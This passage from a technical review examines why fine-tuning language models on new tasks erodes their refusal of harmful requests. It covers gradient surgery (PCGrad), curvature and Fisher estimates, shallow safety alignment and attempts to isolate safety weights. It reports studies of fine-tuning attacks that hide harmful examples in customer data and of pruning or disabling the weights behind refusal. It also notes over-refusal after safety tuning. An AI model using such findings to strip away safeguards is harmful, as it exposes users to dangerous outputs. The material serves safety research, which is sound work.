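At a cosine of −0.6 and ρ = 1, the capability gradient has to be more than 1.67 times as long as the safety gradient.

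Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, argued that when a network learns several tasks at once, conflicting gradients do no harm on their own, since the averaged gradient still lowers the combined loss. They expected harm when conflict coincides with a large difference in gradient length and with high curvature, meaning that the slope changes quickly along the step. The longer gradient then dominates the update, and the first-order estimate, which assumes a constant slope, overstates the gain on the dominant task and understates the damage to the other.

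### Gradient surgery

Yu and colleagues proposed changing the gradients before adding them, which they called gradient surgery. Their method, PCGrad, does nothing when the cosine is zero or positive. When it is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that points against the other. For the capability gradient, the formula is

*g*′<sub>cap</sub> = *g*<sub>cap</sub> − (*g*<sub>cap</sub> · *g*<sub>safe</sub> / |*g*<sub>safe</sub>|²) *g*<sub>safe</sub>

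In the example, this gives (1, 0) + 0.6 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48), which is perpendicular to the safety gradient. The same operation turns the safety gradient into (0, 0.8). A developer can project both gradients, as PCGrad does, or only one.

| Update | Combined gradient | Change in capability loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0.4, 0.8) | −0.040 | −0.040 |
| Project the capability gradient only | (0.04, 1.28) | −0.004 | −0.100 |
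| Project both | (0.64, 1.28) | −0.064 | −0.064 |

Projecting only the capability gradient lets the safety loss fall as much as it would with the safety gradient alone, but capability hardly improves. If the safety gradient were about 7% longer, the capability loss would start to rise.

When two conflicting gradients have equal length, PCGrad steps in the same direction as their plain sum, but further. In this example, projecting both gradients gives (0.64, 1.28), which is exactly 1.6 times the plain sum, (0.4, 0.8). Both losses fall faster because the step is longer, and a developer could get the same effect by raising the step size.

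One-sided projection is also a weighted sum in disguise. When the gradients conflict, the formula above can be rearranged to give

*g*′<sub>cap</sub> + ρ *g*<sub>safe</sub> = *g*<sub>cap</sub> + (ρ + |cos| |*g*<sub>cap</sub>| / |*g*<sub>safe</sub>|) *g*<sub>safe</sub>

In the example, the weight on safety rises from 1 to 1.6. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) proved in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that, in general, each PCGrad step is equivalent to rescaling the task losses. Gradient surgery therefore differs from an ordinary weighted sum mainly in that the weights change from step to step, depending on how sharply the gradients conflict and how long each one is.

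*Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026), a study of networks that learn to satisfy physical equations, shows that PCGrad lowers both of two conflicting losses to first order, but lowers the one with the longer gradient more. Each loss falls in proportion to the square of its gradient's length. If the capability gradient is ten times as long as the safety gradient, the capability loss falls a hundred times as much. A normalised version of PCGrad corrects this by giving the projected gradients equal length before adding them.

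The guarantees also weaken in real training. PCGrad stops wherever two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, even if the summed loss could fall further. Yu and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because gradients from random batches are noisy. But noise can also make gradients conflict in a batch when they don't conflict over the full dataset. *MCPDisCo* (2026), which uses two-sided projection to train tool-using models, warns that the geometry of projection does not guarantee steady improvement when steps are finite and gradient estimates are noisy. *On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a softer projection that removes more of the conflicting part when the estimate of the opposing gradient is more certain. Most fine-tuning uses Adam or a variant, which rescales each weight's update separately, so the final step may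 not follow the projected direction.

### What the measured cosines show

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, studied services that let customers fine-tune a company's model on their own data. A customer can hide harmful examples among ordinary ones, and the company has a small safety dataset with which to defend the model. The main experiments used Google's Gemma-3-4B and SST2, a task in which the model labels film reviews as positive or negative. Yi's team measured the cosine between the gradient on the customer's data and the safety gradient as the share of harmful examples rose:

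| Harmful share of customer data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

On wholly harmless data, the case that matters for ordinary capability training, the gradients did not conflict on average. Even when the dataset consisted entirely of harmful requests with harmful answers, the opposite of what safety data teaches, the cosine was only −0.16.

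Small cosines are normal between gradients with millions of entries. Two random directions in a million-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.001 in magnitude, so even −0.05 is far from what chance would give. But random directions are a poor model of training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) calculates that if directions were random, unrelated fine-tuning should almost never affect the few directions on which safety depends, and reports that real fine-tuning systematically violates this prediction.

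A weak conflict can still do harm if the gradients differ enough in length. With ρ = 1 and a cosine of −0.16, the summed step raises the safety loss only if the customer-data gradient is more than about six times as long as the safety gradient. At −0.05, it has to be more than 20 times as long. Such ratios are plausible, because a model that already refuses well has a low safety loss and probably a short safety gradient. Yu and colleagues proved that one PCGrad step beats one plain step under stricter conditions, which are high curvature, a large enough step, and gradient lengths that differ by a factor of at least about 12 at a cosine of −0.16, or about 40 at −0.05. PCGrad may also help outside these conditions, but their proof does not cover that.

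In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) report much more frequent conflict. Their method trains a model to keep refusing after an attacker has disabled the neurons most involved in refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on safety data and 2,000 examples from SST2, the same film-review task. The two gradients had a negative dot product in "a large fraction of fine-tuning steps", but the paper does not give a percentage.

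The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because Gao's team looked at single steps while Yi's team gave one figure for each dataset. A cosine that averages 0.02 and varies from batch to batch can be negative in nearly half of all steps.

The safety losses also differed. Yi and colleagues mainly used the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, to compare the tuned model's answers to harmful prompts with the original model's. The two models are identical at the start of training, so this loss and its gradient start at zero. If they also used it to compute the cosines, training on harmless data would have left little for the safety loss to correct. Gao and colleagues trained their model to produce a fixed refusal sentence, both normally and with its safety-critical neurons set to zero. The model has to learn to refuse without those neurons,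 which could plausibly interfere with learning SST2. Their figure may reflect interference from this unusual defence more than from ordinary refusal training.

### Conflict in particular attention heads

An average over a whole network can hide strong conflicts in parts of it. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines these conflicts in attention heads, the units in each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Its method, CAST, scores every head before safety tuning and then trains only some of them.

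A head's conflict score is the product of two parts. The first is (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the head's capability and safety gradients. It runs from 0 for gradients in the same direction to 1 for opposite ones. To get the second, Cai's team switched off each head in turn and recorded how much the model's accuracy on MMLU and its refusals of harmful prompts changed. This part is higher if switching off the head affected accuracy more than refusals, relative to other heads. The conflict score is therefore high for heads that have opposing gradients and matter for general ability.

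The gradient part alone can be converted back into cosines. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average cosine was −0.26 for the quarter of heads with the most opposed gradients and 0.34 for the quarter with the least opposed. The average over all heads was about 0.04, and on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B it was also between 0.01 and 0.05. These averages are not quite the same as the cosine of the full gradients, which gives more weight to heads with longer gradients, but they agree well with the 0.02 that Yi and colleagues found. They also show that conflict can be near zero overall but moderate in some heads.

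The team used 10,000 examples for the safety tuning, half with harmful prompts and half with harmless ones, and trained LoRA corrections to one set of attention weights, the query projections. The table gives the average capability score on four knowledge and mathematics benchmarks, then the average rate of resisting harmful prompts, both in percent.

| Model | Before tuning | All heads | Random quarter | Low-conflict quarter | High-conflict quarter |
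|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 66.1 / 67.2 | 36.8 / 90.6 | 57.8 / 94.4 | 61.3 / 92.6 | 56.0 / 91.8 |
| Qwen | 76.9 / 57.3 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 54.8 / 77.3 |
| Mistral | 35.5 / 50.1 | 26.1 / 73.0 | 30.9 / 66.1 | 32.5 / 65.1 | 19.3 / 70.2 |

Most of the gain over full tuning came from updating fewer heads. On Llama, tuning the low-conflict quarter kept 24.6 points more capability than tuning every head, and tuning a random quarter kept 21.0 points more. A random quarter also achieved most of the gain on Qwen and Mistral, although tuning fewer heads made those two models somewhat less safe. The choice of heads also mattered more on them, with a gap between the low-conflict and high-conflict quarters of 18.5 points on Qwen and 13.3 on Mistral, compared with 5.3 on Llama.

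Cai and colleagues conclude that updates to a small group of high-conflict heads cause most of the capability loss. Several of their results don't fit this conclusion well. On Qwen, the two middle quarters of heads did about as badly as the high-conflict quarter, with capability averages of 53.0 and 53.9. When they scored the heads with 100 MMLU questions instead of 500, Qwen's high-conflict quarter kept 73.9 points of capability, almost as much as the low-conflict quarter's 74.7, and was safer. When they scored the heads with mathematics questions from GSM8K, Llama's low-conflict quarter kept only 54.7 points, while the quarter with the next-lowest conflict kept 62.1. They suggest that switching off one head at a time misses heads that matter for long chains of reasoning, because other heads can compensate for them.

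Varying the number of heads trained on Llama gave the most puzzling result. Training the three-quarters of heads with the highest conflict scores left capability at 57.8. Adding the remaining quarter, which have the lowest scores and so should be the safest to train, lowered it to 36.8. If conflict in a few heads were the main cause of the damage, most of it should have appeared before the last quarter was added.

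Full tuning cut Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 87.4% to 20.8%, while MMLU fell from 59.4% to 46.3%. As with the image benchmark MME in Lee's experiments, part of the lost score may reflect new habits of answering and refusing more than lost knowledge. In one example, the tuned model skipped all the working in a sum about frogs in two lakes and gave 66 instead of 81. In another, it refused to work out a babysitter's pay. The safety averages don't measure over-refusal because they count only harmful prompts.

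### Surgery against a well-tuned weighted sum

Gradient surgery amounts to changing the weights on the losses, so it has to be compared with an ordinary weighted sum whose weight and training settings are carefully chosen. In multi-task learning, surgery has done poorly in such comparisons. Kurin and colleagues tested PCGrad and several related methods on recognising digits, labelling faces, interpreting street scenes and controlling simulated robots. No method consistently beat a plain sum of the losses trained with standard measures against overfitting and instability. Stopping training on the plain sum early was often enough to match the specialised methods, which suggested that part of their benefit came from reducing overfitting.

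With 40 face-labelling tasks, PCGrad also took about 35 times as long as the plain sum, because it needs a separate gradient for each task. The extra time is much smaller with only a capability loss and a safety loss.

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022), Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues ran large-scale experiments on language and vision tasks and similarly found that these methods brought no improvement beyond what traditional optimisation could achieve. Kurin and colleagues allowed that simply summing the task losses could fall short in some settings. Safety tuning, which neither team examined, might be one of them.

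The SafeGrad results might answer these doubts. SafeGrad uses projection to remove the part of the customer-data gradient that conflicts with the safety gradient, and leaves the safety gradient unchanged. When 25% of the examples in the customer data were harmful, the model gave unsafe answers to 53.8% of harmful test prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, 37.5% after SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the data, and 4.2% after SafeGrad. SafeGrad caused almost no loss of accuracy on film reviews.

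However, besides adding the projection, SafeGrad gives safety much more weight than SafeInstr does. SafeInstr mixed 100 safety examples into 1,000 customer examples, so safety made up about one-eleventh of the training data. SafeGrad draws a separate safety batch at every step and gives that batch's gradient the same weight as the customer-data gradient.

The loss function also made a big difference. In a test with 20% harmful data, the unsafe-answer rate was 32.7% with SafeInstr, 11.7% with SafeGrad using an ordinary refusal loss, and 4.4% with SafeGrad using the KL loss. With only ten safety examples, the ordinary-loss version of SafeGrad still gave unsafe answers 31.5% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the KL version. Both versions used projection, so projection alone was not enough. None of the five methods that Yi and colleagues compared with SafeGrad uses the same losses and separate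 batches without projection, and their tests of different values of ρ kept projection on. It is therefore unknown how much of the improvement comes from projection.

Gao and colleagues tested a version without projection, which reached 59% accuracy on SST2, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Projecting both gradients raised accuracy to 66%. Their method, which picks one of the two gradients at random and projects only that one, reached 92%, compared with 93% for a model with no defence. It also had lower attack success rates than projecting both gradients or neither.

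This is the strongest result in favour of surgery, but removing conflict does not readily explain it. For any pair of conflicting gradients, the average update under random one-sided projection is exactly halfway between the plain sum and the two-sided projection, so it is surprising that the random method works so much better than both. Gao's team argues that projecting both gradients shrinks the update too much, yet in the worked example above the two-sided update is the longest of the three. The random choice itself may help, or the methods that did worse may have needed different training settings. The team tried safety weights of 0.5, 1 and 2 only with projection, so they did not compare projection with a well-tuned plain sum.

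In CAST, when Cai and colleagues used PCGrad while tuning all of Llama's heads, average capability rose from 36.8 to 59.7 and safety hardly changed. On Qwen, capability rose from 49.9 to 74.1, but safety fell from 88.7 to 77.0. On Mistral, capability rose from 26.1 to 38.6, but safety fell from 73.0 to 58.9, which erased most of what tuning had gained.

The PCGrad runs also had extra data, the MMLU questions used to compute the capability gradient. Projecting the safety gradient away from the capability gradient adds a multiple of the capability gradient to the update, so the model effectively trains on MMLU whenever the two conflict. This may be why Mistral's MMLU score rose to 53.1%, above the 47.0% it had before any tuning. A fair comparison would add the same questions to the plain mixture.

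When the cosine between two gradients is near zero, gradient surgery has little to remove. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) found this when using DPO on a model that both interprets and generates images. The gradients for the two abilities were nearly perpendicular, so PCGrad behaved like ordinary joint training and did not correct a large difference in gradient length. The average cosine on harmless data in SafeGrad suggests the same situation, where choosing the weight ρ well is likely to matter more than projection.

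Surgery also assumes that a developer can remove the harmful part of an update without losing much of the useful part. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt this. In five Llama and Qwen models, the directions in weight space that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour. Avoiding conflict also doesn't guarantee that a model will keep refusing harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), even harmless training examples selected for low conflict pushed attack success rates above 52%.

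## Why capability updates weaken refusal without gradient conflict

When Yi and colleagues trained on harmless data, the capability and safety gradients were almost perpendicular. Yet training on such data often weakens refusal. The first-order estimate can't account for this. It ignores curvature, which may matter most in a model that already refuses well.

### Damage at a low point

Safety tuning should end near a low point of the safety loss, where the gradient is close to zero. For a small update Δ from the weights θ, the new loss is about

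*L*<sub>safe</sub>(θ + Δ) ≈ *L*<sub>safe</sub>(θ) + *g*<sub>safe</sub> · Δ + ½ Δᵀ*H*Δ

where *H* is a matrix that records the curvature in every direction. If *g*<sub>safe</sub> is zero, the middle term vanishes and all the damage comes from the last one, the second-order term.

Suppose a model has two weights, *x* and *y*, and its safety loss is

½ (100*x*² + *y*²)

The safety loss is lowest at (0, 0) and curves 100 times as sharply along *x* as along *y*. Capability training moves the model to (0.1, 1), which raises the safety loss from 0 to ½ (1 + 1) = 1.0. Half of the increase comes from the movement along *x*, although the model moved ten times as far along *y*.

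An update to (−0.1, −1) would do the same damage. Moving the weights in any direction from a minimum of the safety loss raises that loss, so capability data can do damage without opposing safety. Doubling the size of the update quadruples the damage.

Conflict can also appear later. At (0.1, 1), the safety gradient has changed from zero to (10, 1). If capability training keeps pushing in the same direction, the cosine between the two gradients is about −0.2. A researcher who measured the cosine halfway through training would find a conflict that the earlier damage had created.

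Repair takes little training in this example. One step on the safety loss with step size 0.01 moves the model from (0.1, 1) to (0, 0.99). That halves the safety loss and keeps 99% of the movement along *y*.

Real models rarely sit exactly at a low point, and the quadratic formula holds only for small updates. ASR can also jump while the loss changes gradually, because a model's probability of refusing can fall steadily while it still refuses, until it suddenly starts answering.

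### How sharply refusal is curved

No one can compute the full curvature matrix of a model with billions of weights, so researchers estimate parts of it with the Fisher information matrix. For each prompt and answer, they calculate the slope of the answer's log-probability with respect to each weight. The matrix averages the products of these slopes over many examples. For any direction in weight space, it gives the average squared slope, which is large if a small move in that direction changes the model's answers a lot. When the model generates the answers itself, this equals the curvature of the KL divergence between the original model and the moved one. In the two-weight example, the matrix would have 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and the top direction would account for 99% of the total.

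Guo and colleagues estimated this matrix block by block for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 100 harmful prompts with refusals and 100 science questions with correct answers. On average, the top direction accounted for 49% of the curvature for refusals and 27% for science answers, as a share of the sum of the 64 largest values in each block. In the second-to-last layer, the shares were 72% and 22%. Refusal seems to depend on fewer directions than answering science questions does.

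They then trained the model on 10,000 refusals, which lowered the safety curvature about a hundredfold in most layers. When they next trained it on 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, the safety curvature kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in one of the last layer's weight matrices. In a control model trained first on science questions and then on the same kind of ordinary data, the matching rise was only 1.2-fold.

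Guo's team concludes that refusal depends on a narrow pathway near the output. On this view, pretraining teaches the model to recognise harmful content, safety tuning connects that recognition to refusal, and training on harmless data disrupts the connection.

The measurements also have simpler explanations, at least partly. Refusals resemble one another far more than science answers do, so their gradients would tend to line up in any model. The curvature estimate also uses fixed refusals as the answers, regardless of what the model would have written. For a single choice between refusing and answering, with a probability *p* of refusing, the slope of the log-probability is 1 − *p*. This is 0.01 for a model that refuses 99% of the time and 0.7 for one that refuses 30% of the time, and the squares of these slopes differ by a factor of 4,900. Some of the fall in curvature after safety training,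 and some of the later rise, could therefore just reflect how readily the model refuses. This effect can't explain all the changes, because it should have raised the curvature in the middle layers, where it fell.

The extra safety training made the minimum a hundred times flatter but helped little. After the harmless tuning, the model with 10,000 extra refusals still had an ASR of 59.6%, compared with 75.4% for the model without them. This is also hard to explain with a simple curvature account, since a minimum that much flatter should withstand an update much better. Curvature at the starting point is a poor guide to the effect of updates this large.

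### Training on data with little conflict

If conflict were the main cause, choosing harmless examples that conflict least with safety should protect refusal. Guo's team tested this with two published ranking methods, one of which scores an example by how closely its gradient resembles the gradient from openly harmful training data. The table gives the ASR, in percent, on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, after training on 100 Alpaca examples.

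| Llama model | Before | Random examples | Low conflict, first ranking | Low conflict, second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2 | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| With 256 extra refusals | 0.0 | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| With 10,000 extra refusals | 0.0 | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Low-conflict data did less damage than random data in five of the six comparisons, by up to 29 points, and more damage in the sixth. In every case the model then answered more than half of the harmful prompts. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the damage is but is not its root cause.

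This is good evidence against a few conflicting examples causing all the harm, but weaker evidence against conflict in general. The examples are ranked before training starts, so the rankings would not reflect any conflict that develops after the model leaves its low point, as happened in the two-weight example.

Harmful training data is a different case. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tracked a Llama model through training on harmful examples and found that the updates increasingly interfered with the directions that carry refusal, and that generic forgetting did not adequately explain the loss of refusal. The growing interference agrees with the more negative cosines that Yi and colleagues measured as the harmful share of their data grew.

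The size of the update seems to matter at least as much as its direction. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples moved Llama's weights far enough to hurt general knowledge as well, cutting its MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%. LoRA training on 100 examples left MMLU at 68.2% and lowered ASR from 6.2% to 2.4%. With 5,000 examples, LoRA's ASR reached 44.8%, while MMLU fell only to 65.3%.

Guo's team stresses that refusal breaks more easily than other abilities. The Qwen2.5-7B results support this better than the Llama results. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples raised Qwen's attack success rate from 7.3% to 63.6% but lowered its MMLU score by less than five points.

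The experiments covered only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, mainly in English. The study's own safety training used supervised fine-tuning or DPO, not reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model safety-tuned with DPO in the study went from 0% to 67.0% after the same kind of harmless training.

### Whether the model still recognises harm

The routing account implies that a model which has stopped refusing still represents which requests are harmful. Guo's team looked for this information with a logit lens, which decodes a model's internal state at each layer as if that layer were the last. They compared how strongly each state favoured words that begin a refusal with how strongly it favoured words that begin a compliant answer. After harmless tuning, the refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal grew earlier and ended higher.

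They then used activation patching, which means copying an internal state from one model into another and watching what changes. Copying the final layer's state from the refusing model into the tuned one, at the position of the first output token, restored 96.9% of the refusing model's preference for refusal. Copying in the other direction removed that preference.

The 96.9% is less informative than the pattern across layers. Only a normalisation and one matrix multiplication separate the final layer's state from the next-token probabilities, so copying that state copies most of the output. Patches at earlier layers restored much less. If the early layers had done all the damage, a patch just after them should have restored most of the refusals. This evidence is limited, however, because the patches covered only one position and later layers could still use the tuned model's states at all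 the others.

Refusal also came back quickly. Ten safety examples brought ASR back to 0% after tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after tuning on 5,000. This would be expected if the damage lies in a few sharp directions, which a small correction can reach. However, the recovery tests did not measure over-refusal, and recovery may weaken other abilities. For the Llama model with 10,000 extra refusals, recovery after full tuning lowered accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, from 66.5% to 55.8%.

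Starting the model's reply with an apology also helped, without any training. It cut ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 extra refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with 256. Guo's team takes this as a sign that the model's safety-related representations survived.

An earlier experiment makes that inference doubtful. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports what happened when base models, which had never had safety tuning, were given the first words of a refusal to continue. The share of harmful answers from base Llama-2-7B fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on which words were used. Text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one, and a model can learn this from pretraining. Continuing a refusal therefore doesn't show that anything from safety tuning survived.

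Other evidence does suggest that models keep track of harm internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reads a model's internal state at special tokens inserted partway through a response. At those tokens, harmful and harmless responses became easier to tell apart as the response grew longer, even though models mostly refuse at the start. But the paper studied aligned models and did not test whether the signal survives capability training.

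### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues locate the weakness in the opening of the reply rather than in the weights. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful HEx-PHI prompts with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they compared safety-tuned models with their base versions on harmful answers, the models' predictions differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that. They call this shallow safety alignment. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats it as established and uses it to build a defence in which the model assesses the request before it answers.

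Harmless data can weaken refusal because refusal is shallow, depending mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. Chat models learn to open ordinary replies with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while task data usually goes straight to the answer. If a model is very confident in its friendly opening, training on task data produces large gradients on those first few tokens. Qi's team suggests that correcting the friendly openings also weakens the refusal openings.

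Most of the rise in attack success rate (ASR) came early in training, which fits this explanation. When Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained to summarise dialogues, its ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.1% within ten steps, but had reached only 25.5% after more than 600. With a dataset for writing database queries, ASR was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end.

The team then designed a loss that discourages the model from changing its predictions for the first five tokens. It appeared to work very well, but it was used with a warm-up, in which step sizes started small and grew over the first ten steps. The table lists the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, after harmless tuning in runs that separate the effects of the loss and the warm-up.

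| Task | Ordinary training | Warm-up only | New loss only | New loss and warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

Warm-up alone gave nearly all of the benefit, with no loss of task performance. On dialogue summaries, the new loss had no effect without warm-up. With harmful training data, the new loss helped and warm-up did not. So for harmless data, the problem may be large early steps more than anything special about the first tokens. The two explanations are compatible, because the model initially assigns low probability to the opening tokens, which makes the early gradients large. A slower start probably lets the model learn the new format without changing as much.

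Deeper safety training also helped. Qi's team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which a refusal follows the beginning of a harmful answer. After standard fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, this model had an attack success rate of 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for the original model after the same fine-tuning.

Harmless tuning doesn't always have this effect. In the same experiments, Gemma-1.1-7B-IT's ASR started at 1.8% and never exceeded 2.9% on any of the three tasks.

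### Whether safety has weights of its own

If refusal depended on its own small set of weights, a developer could freeze them and train everything else. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) seemed to find such a set. They identified about 3% of the weights in Llama-2 chat models as important for refusals but not for ordinary answers. When these weights were removed, the models stopped refusing but mostly kept their accuracy on six general benchmarks.

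Freezing these weights did not protect refusal, however. Boyi Wei and colleagues froze increasing shares of the weights, starting with those most important to safety, and then trained the rest on 100 Alpaca examples. ASR was 94% both with nothing frozen and with nearly half of the weights frozen, and 89% with two-thirds frozen. Freezing helped noticeably only when training used as few as ten examples. The team suggests that training builds new routes around the frozen weights, which would explain how refusal can break while the weights it needs stay unchanged.

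In Lee's vision-language experiments, freezing whole middle layers worked somewhat better than freezing scattered weights, but most of the damage remained with either method.

Ponkshe and colleagues asked whether safety has its own directions in weight space, even if no individual weights are specific to it. In five Llama and Qwen models, they found the main directions in which alignment or safety tuning had changed the weights. They then trained the models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions.

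The mathematics update and the harmful update had about the same share of their size along the alignment directions, whereas a safety-specific direction should carry much of the harmful update and little of the useful one. Per unit of size, the mathematics update also improved mathematical skill more along these directions than along random ones, and the harmful update increased harmfulness more. Another test used a model trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful examples. Removing the part of its update along the alignment directions reduced both harmfulness and mathematical skill.

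The overlaps between updates support the same conclusion. In the safety-tuned models, the safety update shared more of its main directions with the mathematics update than with the harmful update. Ponkshe's team concludes that these are general learning directions, along which any training has strong effects.

This is compatible with the finding that refusal has highly concentrated curvature. Concentration means that refusal depends heavily on a few directions, but other skills may also need them. In the two-weight example, safety is concentrated along *x*. If the new skill also needs the small movement along *x*, removing that movement would protect refusal but damage the skill.

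Ponkshe's team also found that harmful and useful prompts produce internal states that span largely the same directions. But two groups of states can share nearly all their directions and still differ reliably along one. When Boyi Wei and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single attention heads of Llama-2-7B-Chat, more than half of the heads separated harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. The study by Ponkshe's team is therefore better evidence against filtering weight updates than against the idea that models represent harm. The team also tested only linear subspaces, with mathematics as the main useful skill.

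### How training can bend towards sensitive directions

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer and colleagues argue that a capability update that starts out perpendicular to every sensitive direction often won't stay perpendicular. Their theory has three conditions. The safety loss must be sharply curved in a few directions and nearly flat elsewhere. The capability gradient must start almost perpendicular to those directions. The curvature of the capability loss must then turn the path towards them as training proceeds.

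Suppose the capability loss in the two-weight model is −*y* − 0.2*xy*. At (0, 0) its gradient points only along *y*, so gradient surgery would remove nothing. Once *y* has grown, raising *x* also lowers the loss because of the second term. Over training time *t*, *y* grows roughly as *t* and *x* as 0.1*t*².

| Training time | Position (*x*, *y*) | Safety loss from *x* | Safety loss from *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
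| 0.5 | (0.025, 0.5) | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 1 | (0.1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.4, 2) | 8 | 2 |

Movement along *x* grows with the square of training time, and the loss from *x* grows with the square of that movement. The loss therefore grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies the loss by 16. Springer's team presents this quartic growth as a general law and as the reason refusal seems to fail suddenly.

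The proof doesn't quite establish the law. It approximates the safety loss by a quadratic, with an error that can grow as *t*³. Early in training, *t*³ is larger than *t*⁴ (at *t* = 0.1, it is 0.001 against 0.0001), and nothing in the proof prevents this error from cancelling the quartic term. Springer's team calls the damage "structurally inevitable", but that can be true only when all three conditions hold. They did not measure the third condition, because doing so for a language model takes too much computation.

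In their experiments, they multiplied each finished weight change by the Fisher matrix to estimate the second-order damage, then compared the estimate with a harmfulness score from 1 to 5. The estimate mostly separated damaging datasets from harmless ones with full fine-tuning, but not with LoRA. Because the calculation uses the finished weight change, it shows that movement in sensitive directions is associated with damage, but not that the training path bent toward those directions.

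The damage also varied a lot between models. Full tuning on harmless data raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 1.24 to between 2.15 and 3.42, but it raised Llama-3.2-3B's score only from 1.11 to between 1.38 and 1.77. LoRA training on the same data barely changed the Llama score.

### What the accounts predict for separate training

If the damage is second-order, separating the two kinds of training offers no protection by itself, because nothing in capability training pulls the model back as it drifts along *x*. If a developer adds the safety loss to the bending example at a tenth of its full weight, *x* reaches only about 0.017 at time 1 instead of 0.1. The safety loss from *x* falls from 0.5 to about 0.015, and the model moves only about 5% less along *y*. The curvature theory therefore supports keeping a little safety data in capability training, as replay does, even when the average gradient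 conflict is zero. It also predicts that a single projection at the start will fail, because the sensitive part of the update appears later.

The same reasoning supports a short safety stage at the end. Sharp directions need only small corrections, which is consistent with Guo and colleagues' report of recovery from ten examples. On their routing account, this stage has to reconnect the model's existing recognition of harm to refusal, which should take far less data than teaching the model what is harmful.

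When alignment is shallow, the schedule matters less than the form of the data and the size of the first updates. Capability training after safety tuning should do little harm if its answers begin with tokens that are already likely under the model, if the first updates are small, or if the safety training extended beyond the opening tokens. A developer could then keep the data for the two stages separate.

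Separating the two kinds of training would be easiest if safety depended on a sparse set of weights, because a developer could then train each skill in a different part of the network and combine them freely. The freezing results count against this. If safety shares its directions with general learning, as Ponkshe and colleagues found, then merging a separately trained capability update also merges the damage to safety, and filtering out that damage removes some of the new capability.

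A developer who merges can still shrink the update. In the two-weight example, halving it to (0.05, 0.5) cuts the safety loss by three quarters, from 1.0 to 0.25. If the new skill grows roughly in proportion to the update, the model still keeps about half of the skill.

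## Training on both at once

The curvature account favours mixing some safety data into capability training, whereas Lee and colleagues preferred to train separately and then merge. Calling joint training "suboptimal" requires naming the alternative, because no other method can do better on the exact quantity that joint training minimises.

### What joint training can lose to

Joint training minimises *L*<sub>cap</sub> + ρ *L*<sub>safe</sub>. If a run finds the exact minimum, no other method, such as training in stages, gradient surgery or merging two models, can reach a lower sum, however badly the two goals conflict.

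A jointly trained model can still look worse than other models. A model trained only for capability may have a lower capability loss, and one trained only for safety may have a lower safety loss, but a developer who releases a single model can't have both. Another model may also balance the two goals differently, as Lee's sequential model did when it combined a very low ASR with heavy over-refusal. In practice, training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum. The loss also measures performance on the training examples, while ASR measures it on new prompts, so a model can fit narrow or badly chosen data perfectly and still have a high ASR.

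Only a jointly trained model that does worse than the specialists suggests that the goals themselves compete. In the other cases, a developer might fix the joint run by changing ρ, training for longer or improving the data.

### Mixing ratios and the Pareto frontier

Developers often set the balance through the share of safety examples in the mixture. If that share is *p* and every example counts equally, training minimises

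(1 − *p*) *L*<sub>cap</sub> + *p* *L*<sub>safe</sub>

which is the same as choosing ρ = *p*/(1 − *p*). At the 0.3% that VLGuard makes up in LLaVA's second stage, the capability loss counts about 330 times as much as the safety loss.

Consider a model with one weight, *w*, a capability loss of (*w* − 1)² and a safety loss of *w*². Capability training pulls *w* to 1 and safety training pulls it to 0. Joint training settles at *w* = 1 − *p*:

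| Share of safety data | *w* | Capability loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
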